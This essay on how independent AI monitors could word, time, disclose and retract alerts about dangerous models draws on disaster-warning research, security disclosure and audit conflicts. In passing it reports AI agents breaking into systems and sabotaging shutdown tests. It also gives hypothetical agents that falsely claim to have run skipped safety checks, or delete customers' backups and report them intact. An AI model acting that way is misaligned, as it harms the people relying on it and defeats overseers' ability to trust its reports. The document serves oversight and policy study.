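The US government has chosen a lighter approach that relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's term for all AI. The signers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

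The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may have to help decide what to check, and a company could choose one whose idea of a thorough audit suits the company. This sequence could still work if the auditors' contracts require them to apply the January standards once they exist.

Besides METR, Anthropic is already working with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it isn't neutral. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar conflict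 of interest, since it earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it.

### Developers who warn about their own models

Developers are the best informed source of warnings about their models, but also the least independent. They have the logs and can test a model months before anyone else. They also sell the model, so when they warn that it is dangerously powerful, they are also telling investors that it is powerful. Critics have called such warnings marketing since at least 2019.

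When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications." It released a small version immediately and larger ones in stages. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

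In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

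Anthropic's warning was better because it named a specific ability that outsiders could measure and gave people who could repair software a reason and a tool to do so. OpenAI's concern about misuse was reasonable, but the delay gave most readers nothing to do. Neither company ended up losing much by issuing its warning, because GPT-2 wasn't a product and Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to the public about two months after announcing the restriction.

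The charge that a developer's warning is marketing gives people a reason to check the warning but not to dismiss it, because the charge can be true and the warning still correct. Epoch AI's finding about exploits would be just as accurate if Anthropic had announced the restriction only to impress investors.

Warnings about abilities that make a model look impressive, such as hacking, probably need the most checking, because companies have a commercial reason to publicize them. Companies have little reason to talk about failures that make a model look unreliable. OpenAI announced its worries about GPT-2 on the day it unveiled the model, but confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after outsiders published the story. A developer that volunteers an embarrassing failure, as Anthropic did with its first three break-ins, is much harder to accuse of marketing. An independent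 monitor is most useful for the embarrassing failures that developers don't volunteer.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that independence helps a monitor's credibility. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so government endorsement of a monitor would not reassure everyone. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, respondents trusted university researchers and the US military most to develop AI, with about half expressing confidence in each. Gallup found in 2025 that most Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and that fewer wanted the government or the companies to do it.

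These surveys asked who should build, regulate or test AI, not whose warning people would act on. They also asked about broad groups rather than specific organizations such as METR or Apollo Research. Most of the public has probably never heard of either, and may not know whether to count them as "independent experts" or "the AI industry." The free tokens they receive and the former industry staff they employ could lead people to either view.

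In a 1951 persuasion experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Roughly three times as many students changed their minds when the source seemed trustworthy as when it didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source. If alerts work in the same way, a monitor's reputation matters most in the first days after an alert, when people have to decide whether to act.

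In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that prosecutors should have less power. When he argued against his own interest that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. A developer's warning about a dangerous model might hurt its interests by bringing regulation or help them by bringing publicity. People who see the warning mainly as publicity will probably discount it, while those who think it will cost the company money may find it more convincing than the same warning from an activist.

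Security teams and regulators, who can do the most about an AI alert, are also better able to judge evidence directly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because other scientists can then check their reasoning and expose evaluators who are incompetent or overly friendly. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says of that investigation that for a careful reader, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine." Six weeks later, METR could not put readers of its Anthropic assessment in as good a position to interpret the evidence.

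### Changing who pays

When a company pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters. Factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

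AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and someone else could assign the evaluators. But only a handful of organizations can investigate a frontier model, and they often disagree about what the results mean. In Gujarat, many firms could measure smoke from a chimney, and inspectors could check their readings against a legal limit. The experiment there also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that a fund would work without the rechecks.

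METR avoids taking payment from developers by relying on donations. But several of its funders support work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and a skeptic may think they want to hear that AI is dangerous. Skeptics may also doubt a government-funded institute, because a government that wants its country to lead in AI may not want the institute to embarrass a domestic company.

### Requiring several monitors to agree

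A developer or donor would find it harder to influence three monitors than one. Agreement among monitors can also reduce false alarms. Suppose that in the invented year used earlier, with 10 real dangers among 1,000 signals, each monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Rule for issuing an alert | Dangers caught, out of 10 | False alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor decides alone | 9 | about 50 |
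| Two of three must agree | 9.7 | about 7 |
| All three must agree | 7.3 | about 0.1 |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangers than relying on a single monitor. If all three must agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but the monitors miss more than a quarter of the dangers. Any one monitor could also block an alert, so a developer would have to win over only one of them to prevent it.

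As with a second check by one monitor, these figures assume that mistakes are independent, and that assumption is the main weakness of joint sign-off. If all three organizations had read the same redacted report, the extra signatures would make the alert look stronger than it was. Agreement would mean more if each monitor had its own access, but developers might not want to host three teams. Getting three signatures also takes time, so a monitor may have to issue a watch alone and save joint sign-off for a full warning.

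### Publishing forecasts

A monitor can build a track record without waiting for a catastrophe if it publishes dated predictions with probabilities, which others can then score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

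A monitor's forecasts can reveal whether it tends to exaggerate. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who also investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's November estimate of a factor of about two surprised people who had predicted less. Their forecasts were probably too low, which counts against their foresight but makes it harder to accuse them of finding what they had set out to find.

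METR can also point to a partial confirmation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about the July models.

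A monitor needs a long time to build a useful forecasting record. Suppose it gives ten different events a 20% chance each, and four of them happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or more about 12% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the monitor underestimates risk. Stronger evidence would require dozens of forecasts, and catastrophes are too rare to supply them. The monitor would have to forecast smaller events, such as whether another developer will disclose a break-in by its agents within three months. Being good at that doesn't guarantee being good at judging catastrophic risk. Someone else should choose the questions, because a monitor that picks its own can improve its score by predicting things that are nearly certain.

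## What an alert should say and who should hear it first

Readers who trust a monitor may still ignore its alert if they can't tell whether it affects them or what to do about it. Most research on how to word warnings concerns storms, fires and chemical leaks, but much of it also applies to alerts about AI.

### Five things to include

In 1990 the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen described the steps between receiving a warning and acting on it. People have to understand the warning, believe it, conclude that it applies to them and decide what to do. Along the way they usually look for confirmation, for example by calling a neighbor, and that takes time. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), a collection of ready-made wording for US phone alerts, lists five kinds of information that Mileti and Sorensen found helpful:

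- who is sending the warning
- what the hazard is and what it could do to people
- which places and people are at risk
- when to start taking precautions and when to have finished
- which precautions to take

Few warnings include all five elements. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022. Only 8.5% were complete, and the rest most often left out the sender and the time.

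*Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) describes an experiment in which 973 people from New York City each read one of three kinds of message about a hazard such as a blackout or a police incident. One police message told people to stay inside and lock their doors, but didn't name the sender or a street. Another, written from the lexicon, named the city's emergency agency, the intersection to avoid and a web page with updates. The lexicon messages did best on understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could protect themselves. However, the kind of message didn't affect whether people thought the danger applied to them or how able they felt to decide what to do. A repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities also favored the lexicon.

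These experiments measured what people thought of a message about an imaginary event, not what they did.

In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed each of the five elements in turn from messages about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect of each omission depended on the hazard, so there is no obvious element for a monitor to drop when space is short.

An AI alert should name the model, its version and the access it has, just as a hazard warning names a place. A company that reads about a danger from "advanced AI agents" can't tell whether its own agent is one of them. Jargon can also confuse readers. Sutton (2025) testified that some places use levels 1, 2 and 3 for wildfire and flood evacuations, while their neighbors use "ready," "set" and "go." A reader who doesn't follow AI research would probably find "Level 2 misalignment" just as puzzling.

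### Advice that readers can follow

In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students frightening booklets about tetanus. Some booklets also included a campus map showing the health center and asked students to plan when they would go. About 28% of the students who received these instructions got a tetanus shot, compared with 3% of those who received only the frightening information.

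Fear without useful advice can also backfire. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) reviewed experiments on frightening health messages and found that a strong threat combined with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger. Telling the public that a model resists shutdown, without telling them what they can do about it, could easily have this effect.

People can do different things about an AI alert depending on their job, and they need different details.

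| Reader | What they can do quickly | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| People using an AI assistant | Remove its access to email, files or payments; change exposed passwords | The product's everyday name |
| Companies running the model | Cut off internet access; require human approval for risky steps; return to an earlier version | Which versions and settings are affected |
| Security teams | Search logs; replace credentials | What to search for, and from what date |
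| Other developers | Repeat the test on their own models; search their own records | How the test worked |
| Regulators | Demand records; restrict the model where the law allows | The facts, and which legal duties may apply |

A short message can't hold all of this, so the public alert should contain the precautions most of its readers can take and link to a technical notice for the rest. If the first two rows would be empty, the monitor probably needs to issue only the technical notice.

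### Probabilities, words and commands

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a senior official who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Organizations define words like "likely" differently. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, uses "likely" for a probability of more than 66%, US intelligence agencies use it for 55–80%, and the rules for US phone alerts define it as 50% or more. Under the cost-loss rule, an AI alert can be worth issuing at a much lower probability than any of these, so a monitor shouldn't write "likely" when it means "worth acting on."

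Readers don't follow the official definitions of probability words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean less probable, and "very unlikely" more probable, than the panel meant.

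People understand probability phrases much better when the numbers are printed beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. Average agreement with the intended meaning was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when a range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)." A link to a table of definitions didn't help substantially. In an earlier study, people opened such a table only about one time in eight.

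Research cited in *Lost in Translation?* found that people take the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is very bad. A monitor that warns of "a small chance of catastrophe" may therefore alarm people more than it intended.

Readers can also misinterpret numbers. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many in the European cities thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A reader could similarly take "The model lied in 30% of tests" to mean that it lies to 30% of customers. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that people given the probability of an event within a period often think the risk is greatest at the end of it. A customer told of a danger "within 30 days" might therefore wait three weeks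 to respond.

An alert could tell people what to do instead of giving them a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared the two approaches in a game where players could pay to avoid the risk of a loss. Plain recommendations were better at persuading players to carry on as usual, while probabilities were better at persuading them to take steps they would not have taken without the forecast. Unqualified recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they look wrong whenever nothing happens. Combining a recommendation with a probability gave most of the benefits of both. Explaining how the forecaster turned probabilities into recommendations was a poor substitute for giving the probability itself.

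The road-salting experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn suggested the same thing. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a review of the wider research, also concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well.

Admitting uncertainty may slightly reduce trust in a monitor. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five studies in which numerical uncertainty did little harm to trust, while explicit verbal statements of uncertainty slightly reduced it. But *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range of predicted COVID-19 deaths instead of a single figure. A monitor should still admit uncertainty, because a single figure for an AI danger would nearly always be falsely precise.

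An alert can give firm advice even when the danger is uncertain. Police who receive a bomb threat can tell everyone to leave the building now while admitting that they don't know whether there is a bomb.

### How security researchers disclose software flaws

Once a monitor knows what to say, it has to decide whom to tell first. Computer security researchers have argued about this for decades. In the 1990s many of them published flaws as soon as they found them, because software companies ignored private reports.

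The usual practice for software flaws is now coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who prepares a fix, and the details become public once the fix is ready or a deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, has allowed 120. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

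Publicity seems to make companies act faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that, at any given moment, a software maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix once a flaw was public.

In July 2025 Project Zero began testing a further step. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. This lets the public track the deadline while giving attackers very little information.

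### The 2024 proposal for AI capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues adapted coordinated disclosure to "dual-use" AI capabilities, which could do serious harm but may also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts and proposed three roles:

- Finders discover the capability. They may be developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers.
- A coordinator, ideally within the US government, collects their reports and decides which ones matter.
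- Defenders receive those reports and act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies, cloud companies and, for biological dangers, firms that make DNA to order.

In the paper's main example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws in power grids and other systems. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

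The example works because CISA already has the job of defending infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues found that nobody was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as deception by a model, so a coordinator might have nowhere to send reports about them.

Governments have adopted only parts of this. The proposal built on a 2023 executive order that made developers of the largest models report test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and the EU now require some incident reports, but those rules mostly cover harm that has already happened. The closest real case is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic was both finder and coordinator. The company also announced the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview while defenders were still making repairs, so its rivals knew what was possible.

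*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a wider group of recipients. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments, but evidence of dangerous capabilities, deception and near misses would also go to independent experts and to other developers that shared their own. Neither proposal specifies when the public should find out.

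### Private notice or immediate publication

Giving private notice first allows the developer time to fix the problem, keeps instructions from attackers, and may let the monitor discover that it was wrong. O'Brien and colleagues add that defenders have longer to prepare if hostile groups don't know a capability exists, which is a reason to keep even the general finding quiet for a while.

People who favor immediate publication point out that the developer benefits from each day an alert is delayed. A monitor that depends on the developer for access may keep agreeing to extensions, as a regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees. Customers remain exposed, and other developers may have the same problem without knowing it. The public also has a claim to the information. People who bear a risk they didn't choose can't press for better rules if they hear only about problems companies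 have already solved.

Which argument is stronger depends on who does the harm. An attacker has to learn about a software flaw before using it, so secrecy protects people. A model that deceives its users does harm without an attacker, so keeping the deception secret protects only the developer and stops users from checking the model's work.

A monitor could therefore start with private notice and publish as soon as any of these conditions is met:

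- The behavior has affected someone outside the developer, and others could protect themselves.
- Someone else has published the finding, or attackers are using it.
- A fix or a safe setting is available.
- The developer is about to give more people access to the model without fixing the problem.
- The developer has refused to act, or hasn't replied within 7 days.
- The deadline has passed, which is 30 days for a behavior and 90 days for a capability.

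The 90-day limit comes from software practice, and the limit for AI behavior is shorter because customers are usually already relying on the model. If the developer needs longer, a government institute could grant one extension and publish its reason. The monitor should also send the private notice to that institute, because a warning sent only to the developer may never reach anyone with the power to act, as happened inside OpenAI in May 2026. After a week, the monitor could also announce that it has reported something, as Project Zero does.

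Meeting a condition determines when to publish a finding, but how prominently to publish it still depends on the evidence. If the evidence is weak, the finding should appear only as a register entry or a technical notice.

Suppose a monitor finds that an unreleased model can take over a common type of controller in water treatment plants. The monitor tells the developer, the controller's manufacturer and CISA. On the first day, no condition for publishing is met, since nobody has suffered harm and publishing would mostly help attackers. If the manufacturer releases a patch on day 40, the monitor publishes and tells water companies to install it. If there is still no patch and the developer wants to launch the model on day 40, the monitor publishes before the launch.

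If there is no patch by day 90, the monitor tells water companies to disconnect the controllers from the internet, without describing the attack. Unfortunately, this shows attackers where to look. But other models may soon be capable of the same attack, so staying silent protects the plants less each month.

The rule works badly for a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus, because there may be no patch and no useful precaution for the public to take. In that case the monitor should publish only that it has reported a serious biological risk, and share the details only with governments.

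Suppose a monitor has seen, only in tests, that a coding agent already on sale sometimes claims to have run safety checks that it skipped. The developer gets seven days to search its logs for real cases. If it finds any, the monitor publishes an alert that day and tells customers to run the checks themselves. If it finds none, the monitor publishes a technical notice by day 30. Describing the behavior carries little risk, but the monitor should withhold the exact test prompts, because developers train models on text from the web and a later model could learn to recognize the test.

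### A sample alert

The monitor, developer and model in this 120-word alert are invented.

> The Aldermoor Institute, an independent AI monitor, issued this WATCH on March 3, 2027, at 15:00 UTC. Tessaly 3, a coding agent made by Corran Labs, has deleted customers' backups and reported them intact. This affects companies that let Tessaly 3 delete files. The chat app is not affected. Before the agent's next job, REMOVE its permission to delete files. Today, CHECK that your backups open. You can keep using the model. Logs from two companies confirm the deletions, but the cause is unknown. Aldermoor thinks it likely (60–80%) that at least one more company has lost backups. Corran Labs has confirmed the logs and is working on a fix. Aldermoor will issue an update by March 5. This alert expires on March 17 unless renewed. The evidence is in entry 41 of the Aldermoor register.

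The opening line identifies the sender, which US phone alerts often omit. Few readers will have heard of Aldermoor, so the line also describes it. "Watch" is jargon, but readers can follow the instructions without knowing the word.

The description of the hazard covers only what the agent did. It doesn't say "Tessaly 3 is scheming against its users," because two sets of logs aren't enough evidence of motive. Mentioning the lost backups also gives readers a better idea of the severity than a label such as "moderate" would.

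The line on who is affected lets most people stop reading. It mentions the chat app because the app has many more users than the coding agent, and those users would worry if it were left out.

The instructions include times, and the capital letters draw attention to the two verbs. Removing one permission takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Without the last sentence, customers might abandon the model.

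Aldermoor is sure that the deletions happened but not why, so it states the deletions and their possible cause separately. The precautions make sense whatever the cause.

The alert states, in both words and numbers, the probability of an event that someone can later check. Customers would rather know the chance that their own backups are gone, but two cases aren't enough to estimate that.

Corran's confirmation makes the alert more believable and shows that Aldermoor contacted the company first. Aldermoor issued the alert before the fix because the agent had already harmed customers and others could protect themselves if warned.

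Readers learn from the final line when to check again and when the watch will expire. The register entry lists file names and dates for security teams to search for, which would clutter the alert for other readers.

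## Lowering, correcting and retracting an alert

Aldermoor's invented watch has an expiry date, but a monitor will often learn something important before an alert expires. The monitor can then change the alert in one of four ways, and each implies something different about the decision to issue it.

| Act | When a monitor should do it | What it implies about the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | The danger was real and has passed | The alert was true |
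| Lowering | New evidence makes the danger look less likely or less severe | The decision may have been right on the evidence available |
| Correcting | A detail, such as a version number, was wrong | The decision stands, unless it depended on that detail |
| Retracting | The monitor should never have issued the alert | The decision was wrong when the monitor made it |

Official announcements often don't distinguish between lowering, correcting and retracting an alert. Tsunami centers "cancelled" both Hawaii's alert in July 2025, after real waves had subsided, and California's in December 2024, when no damaging wave had come.

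The same distinctions apply to AI findings. When Anthropic revised its account of what its models had believed, this was a correction rather than a retraction, because the break-ins had happened whatever the models believed. DeepMind's shutdown tests gave reason to lower concern about a survival drive, but they did not change Palisade's count of sabotaged runs.

A false alarm doesn't always call for a retraction. If a monitor followed its own evidence standard and there turned out to be no danger, it should lower the alert to nothing and explain why. It should retract an alert based on a faked transcript, even if the model later proves dangerous.

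### An asteroid alert that astronomers expected to lower

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. It was about 60 meters across, big enough to devastate a city.

Astronomers rate such objects on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (a certain collision that causes a global climatic catastrophe). The rating depends on the probability of an impact and the damage it would do, but not on how soon it would happen. Under NASA's published wording, an asteroid is at Level 3 if it has at least a 1% chance of a collision "capable of localized destruction."

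The asteroid reached Level 1 within days and Level 3 in late January. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and a review for the agency, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), give these estimates:

| Date | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact |
|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | about 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
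| January 28 | 1.2% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

The probability rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid would be in 2032. Suppose they know only that it will cross a line 1,000 Earth-widths long, with Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 0.1%. Better observations shorten the line to 50 Earth-widths, with Earth still on it, and the chance rises to 2%. Then the line shrinks to 20 Earth-widths and no longer includes Earth, so the chance falls to almost nothing. If the asteroid had been heading for Earth, the probability would have risen in the same way at first, then continued to 100%.

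ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this rise and fall a well understood pattern. It also follows from the threshold, because if a 1% estimate is accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that receive one will miss. Astronomers should therefore expect to lower nearly every Level 3 rating. According to the definition of Level 3, new observations will "most likely" return the asteroid to Level 0. The scale was revised in 2005 to make this clearer, according to FOX Weather's *What is the 'Torino Scale' when it comes to asteroid impact risk?*

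The International Asteroid Warning Network had agreed in advance to issue a notice whenever an object more than 10 meters across passed a 1% chance of impact, so nobody had to decide in January whether a notice would look alarmist. On February 24, NASA's planetary defense officer sent closing notices to the government agencies, UN office and observatories that had received the first notices.

Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success." Still, reporters kept asking why the probability changed, and one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include countries that weren't at risk. The review relied on experts, emails and news coverage, so it can't show whether the public trusted astronomers more or less afterward.

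After the alert for Earth was lowered, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, which astronomers ruled out only after further observations in February 2026, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:07 am on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek shelter and included the words "This is not a drill."

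Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018) reprints the findings of investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US alert systems. A supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the officers coming on shift. The recording repeated the word "exercise" three times at the start and again at the end, but it also included the "not a drill" sentence from the script for a real attack. One officer reported hearing only that sentence and sent the alert. Colleagues in the room knew it was a drill, but the agency didn't require a second person to approve an alert.

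The agency learned of its mistake almost immediately, but took 38 minutes to correct it through the systems that had carried the alert.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sent the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director told the governor it was false |
| 8:12 | The agency stopped the systems from repeating the alert |
| 8:13 | Staff began calling counties and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the agency's own lines |
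| 8:20 | The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known the password to his Twitter account, shared the post |
| 8:27 | Staff met to discuss which type of message to use for a correction |
| 8:31 | A supervisor began writing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reached phones, radios and televisions |

Stopping the repeats at 8:12 did not remove the alert from phones that had already received it or send them a new message. A member of Congress publicly denied the alert before the agency did, posting "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter at 8:19, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

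The FCC blamed the delay in correcting Hawaii's false missile alert largely on the alerting agency's lack of preparation. The agency had not expected to send a false alert, so it had no procedure or ready-made message for correcting one. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony on behalf of the FCC, recommended that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the alert. Someone who gets a warning by phone may never look at the agency's Twitter account.

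Hawaii has since written a correction template and now requires two officers to approve each alert. Progress has been slower nationally, and in an order published in December 2025, the FCC (2025) was still considering whether phone companies should have to support an "all-clear" template.

### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for about three months in early 2009. A local technician unofficially predicted larger ones. At least two of these predictions were false alarms, and some people left their towns. The national civil protection department brought a panel of experts to the city on March 31. In a wiretapped call beforehand, its head told a local official, "we want to reassure the public."

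Before the panel met, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told reporters that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. This was wrong. On April 6 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. One resident, Vincenzo Vittorini, later described debating with his family whether to spend that night outdoors, a local custom after tremors. He remembered the official statements and persuaded them to stay inside. The building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter.

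In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Shore (2012), in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, called that view misguided and described the events as a failure of risk assessment. Physics World reported that the judge, in the written reasons, criticized the defendants' "uncritical" part in a "media operation."

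In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Their lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. A year later, Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

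The seismologist Thomas Jordan, who led an international review after the earthquake, opposed the prosecution but criticized the reassurance. In *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013), he estimates that a week beforehand, raising an alarm was more than 100 times as likely to prove wrong as staying silent. Yet the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake to perhaps 100 times its normal level. Officials let themselves be drawn into answering yes or no to whether a big earthquake was coming, and residents took the answer as an "anti-alarm," a promise that it wasn't.

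The cost-loss rule explains why the evidence could be too weak for an alarm and too strong for an all-clear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evacuating costs a household 100, sleeping outdoors costs 1, and either would prevent a loss of 10,000. Evacuation is worthwhile if the probability of an earthquake is above 1%, and sleeping outdoors if it is above 0.01%. Officials should therefore give an all-clear for sleeping indoors only if the probability is below 0.01%. If it is 0.1%, they should tell people that the risk has risen and that a night outdoors is sensible.

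An AI monitor should treat lowering an alert and giving an all-clear as separate decisions, and it needs stronger evidence for the all-clear. If the probability of a danger falls from 30% to 5%, the monitor may be right to stop asking customers to abandon a model. But it shouldn't tell them that the model is safe, because they might then restore an agent's access to files and payments.

### What people remember after a correction

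In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less if the correction also included evidence of another cause, arson. Psychologists call this reliance on retracted information the continued influence effect.

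Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most of the influence of false information, but not quite all of it. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error. They worked less well after a delay, or when the original source was credible or had repeated the claim. A respected monitor's mistakes may therefore be harder to undo than an unknown blogger's, which is another reason to correct them quickly.

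Evidence is mixed on whether admitting an error reduces trust. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that when news outlets corrected their stories, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 scientists about a researcher whose finding had failed to replicate. The researcher's reputation suffered less if the researcher admitted being wrong.

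These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. An outlet that corrects a story looks worse than one whose readers never learn of a mistake. But when everyone already knows about a mistake, a scientist who admits it looks better than one who denies it. An AI monitor is usually in the scientist's position, because a developer it has wrongly accused will publicize the mistake.

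How well an apology works may also depend on the kind of error. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accountant was accused of not knowing the rules, but less when accused of cheating deliberately. By analogy, a monitor that misread a log can probably regain trust by admitting it. If people suspect it of changing a result to please a donor, an apology may only confirm their suspicion, and an outside review would do more to restore trust.

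None of these experiments tested the retraction of a public warning. They do suggest what one should contain. Suppose Aldermoor learns that a faulty backup service had deleted the customers' files and recorded the deletions under Tessaly 3's name. It could write:

> The Aldermoor Institute RETRACTS its March 3 watch about Tessaly 3. We should not have issued it. A fault in a backup service deleted the files and wrongly logged the agent as the cause. Our rules required us to check the service's own records first, and we did not. We now have no evidence that Tessaly 3 deletes backups. We have not tested whether it is safe to let the agent delete files. Entry 41 of our register gives the full explanation.

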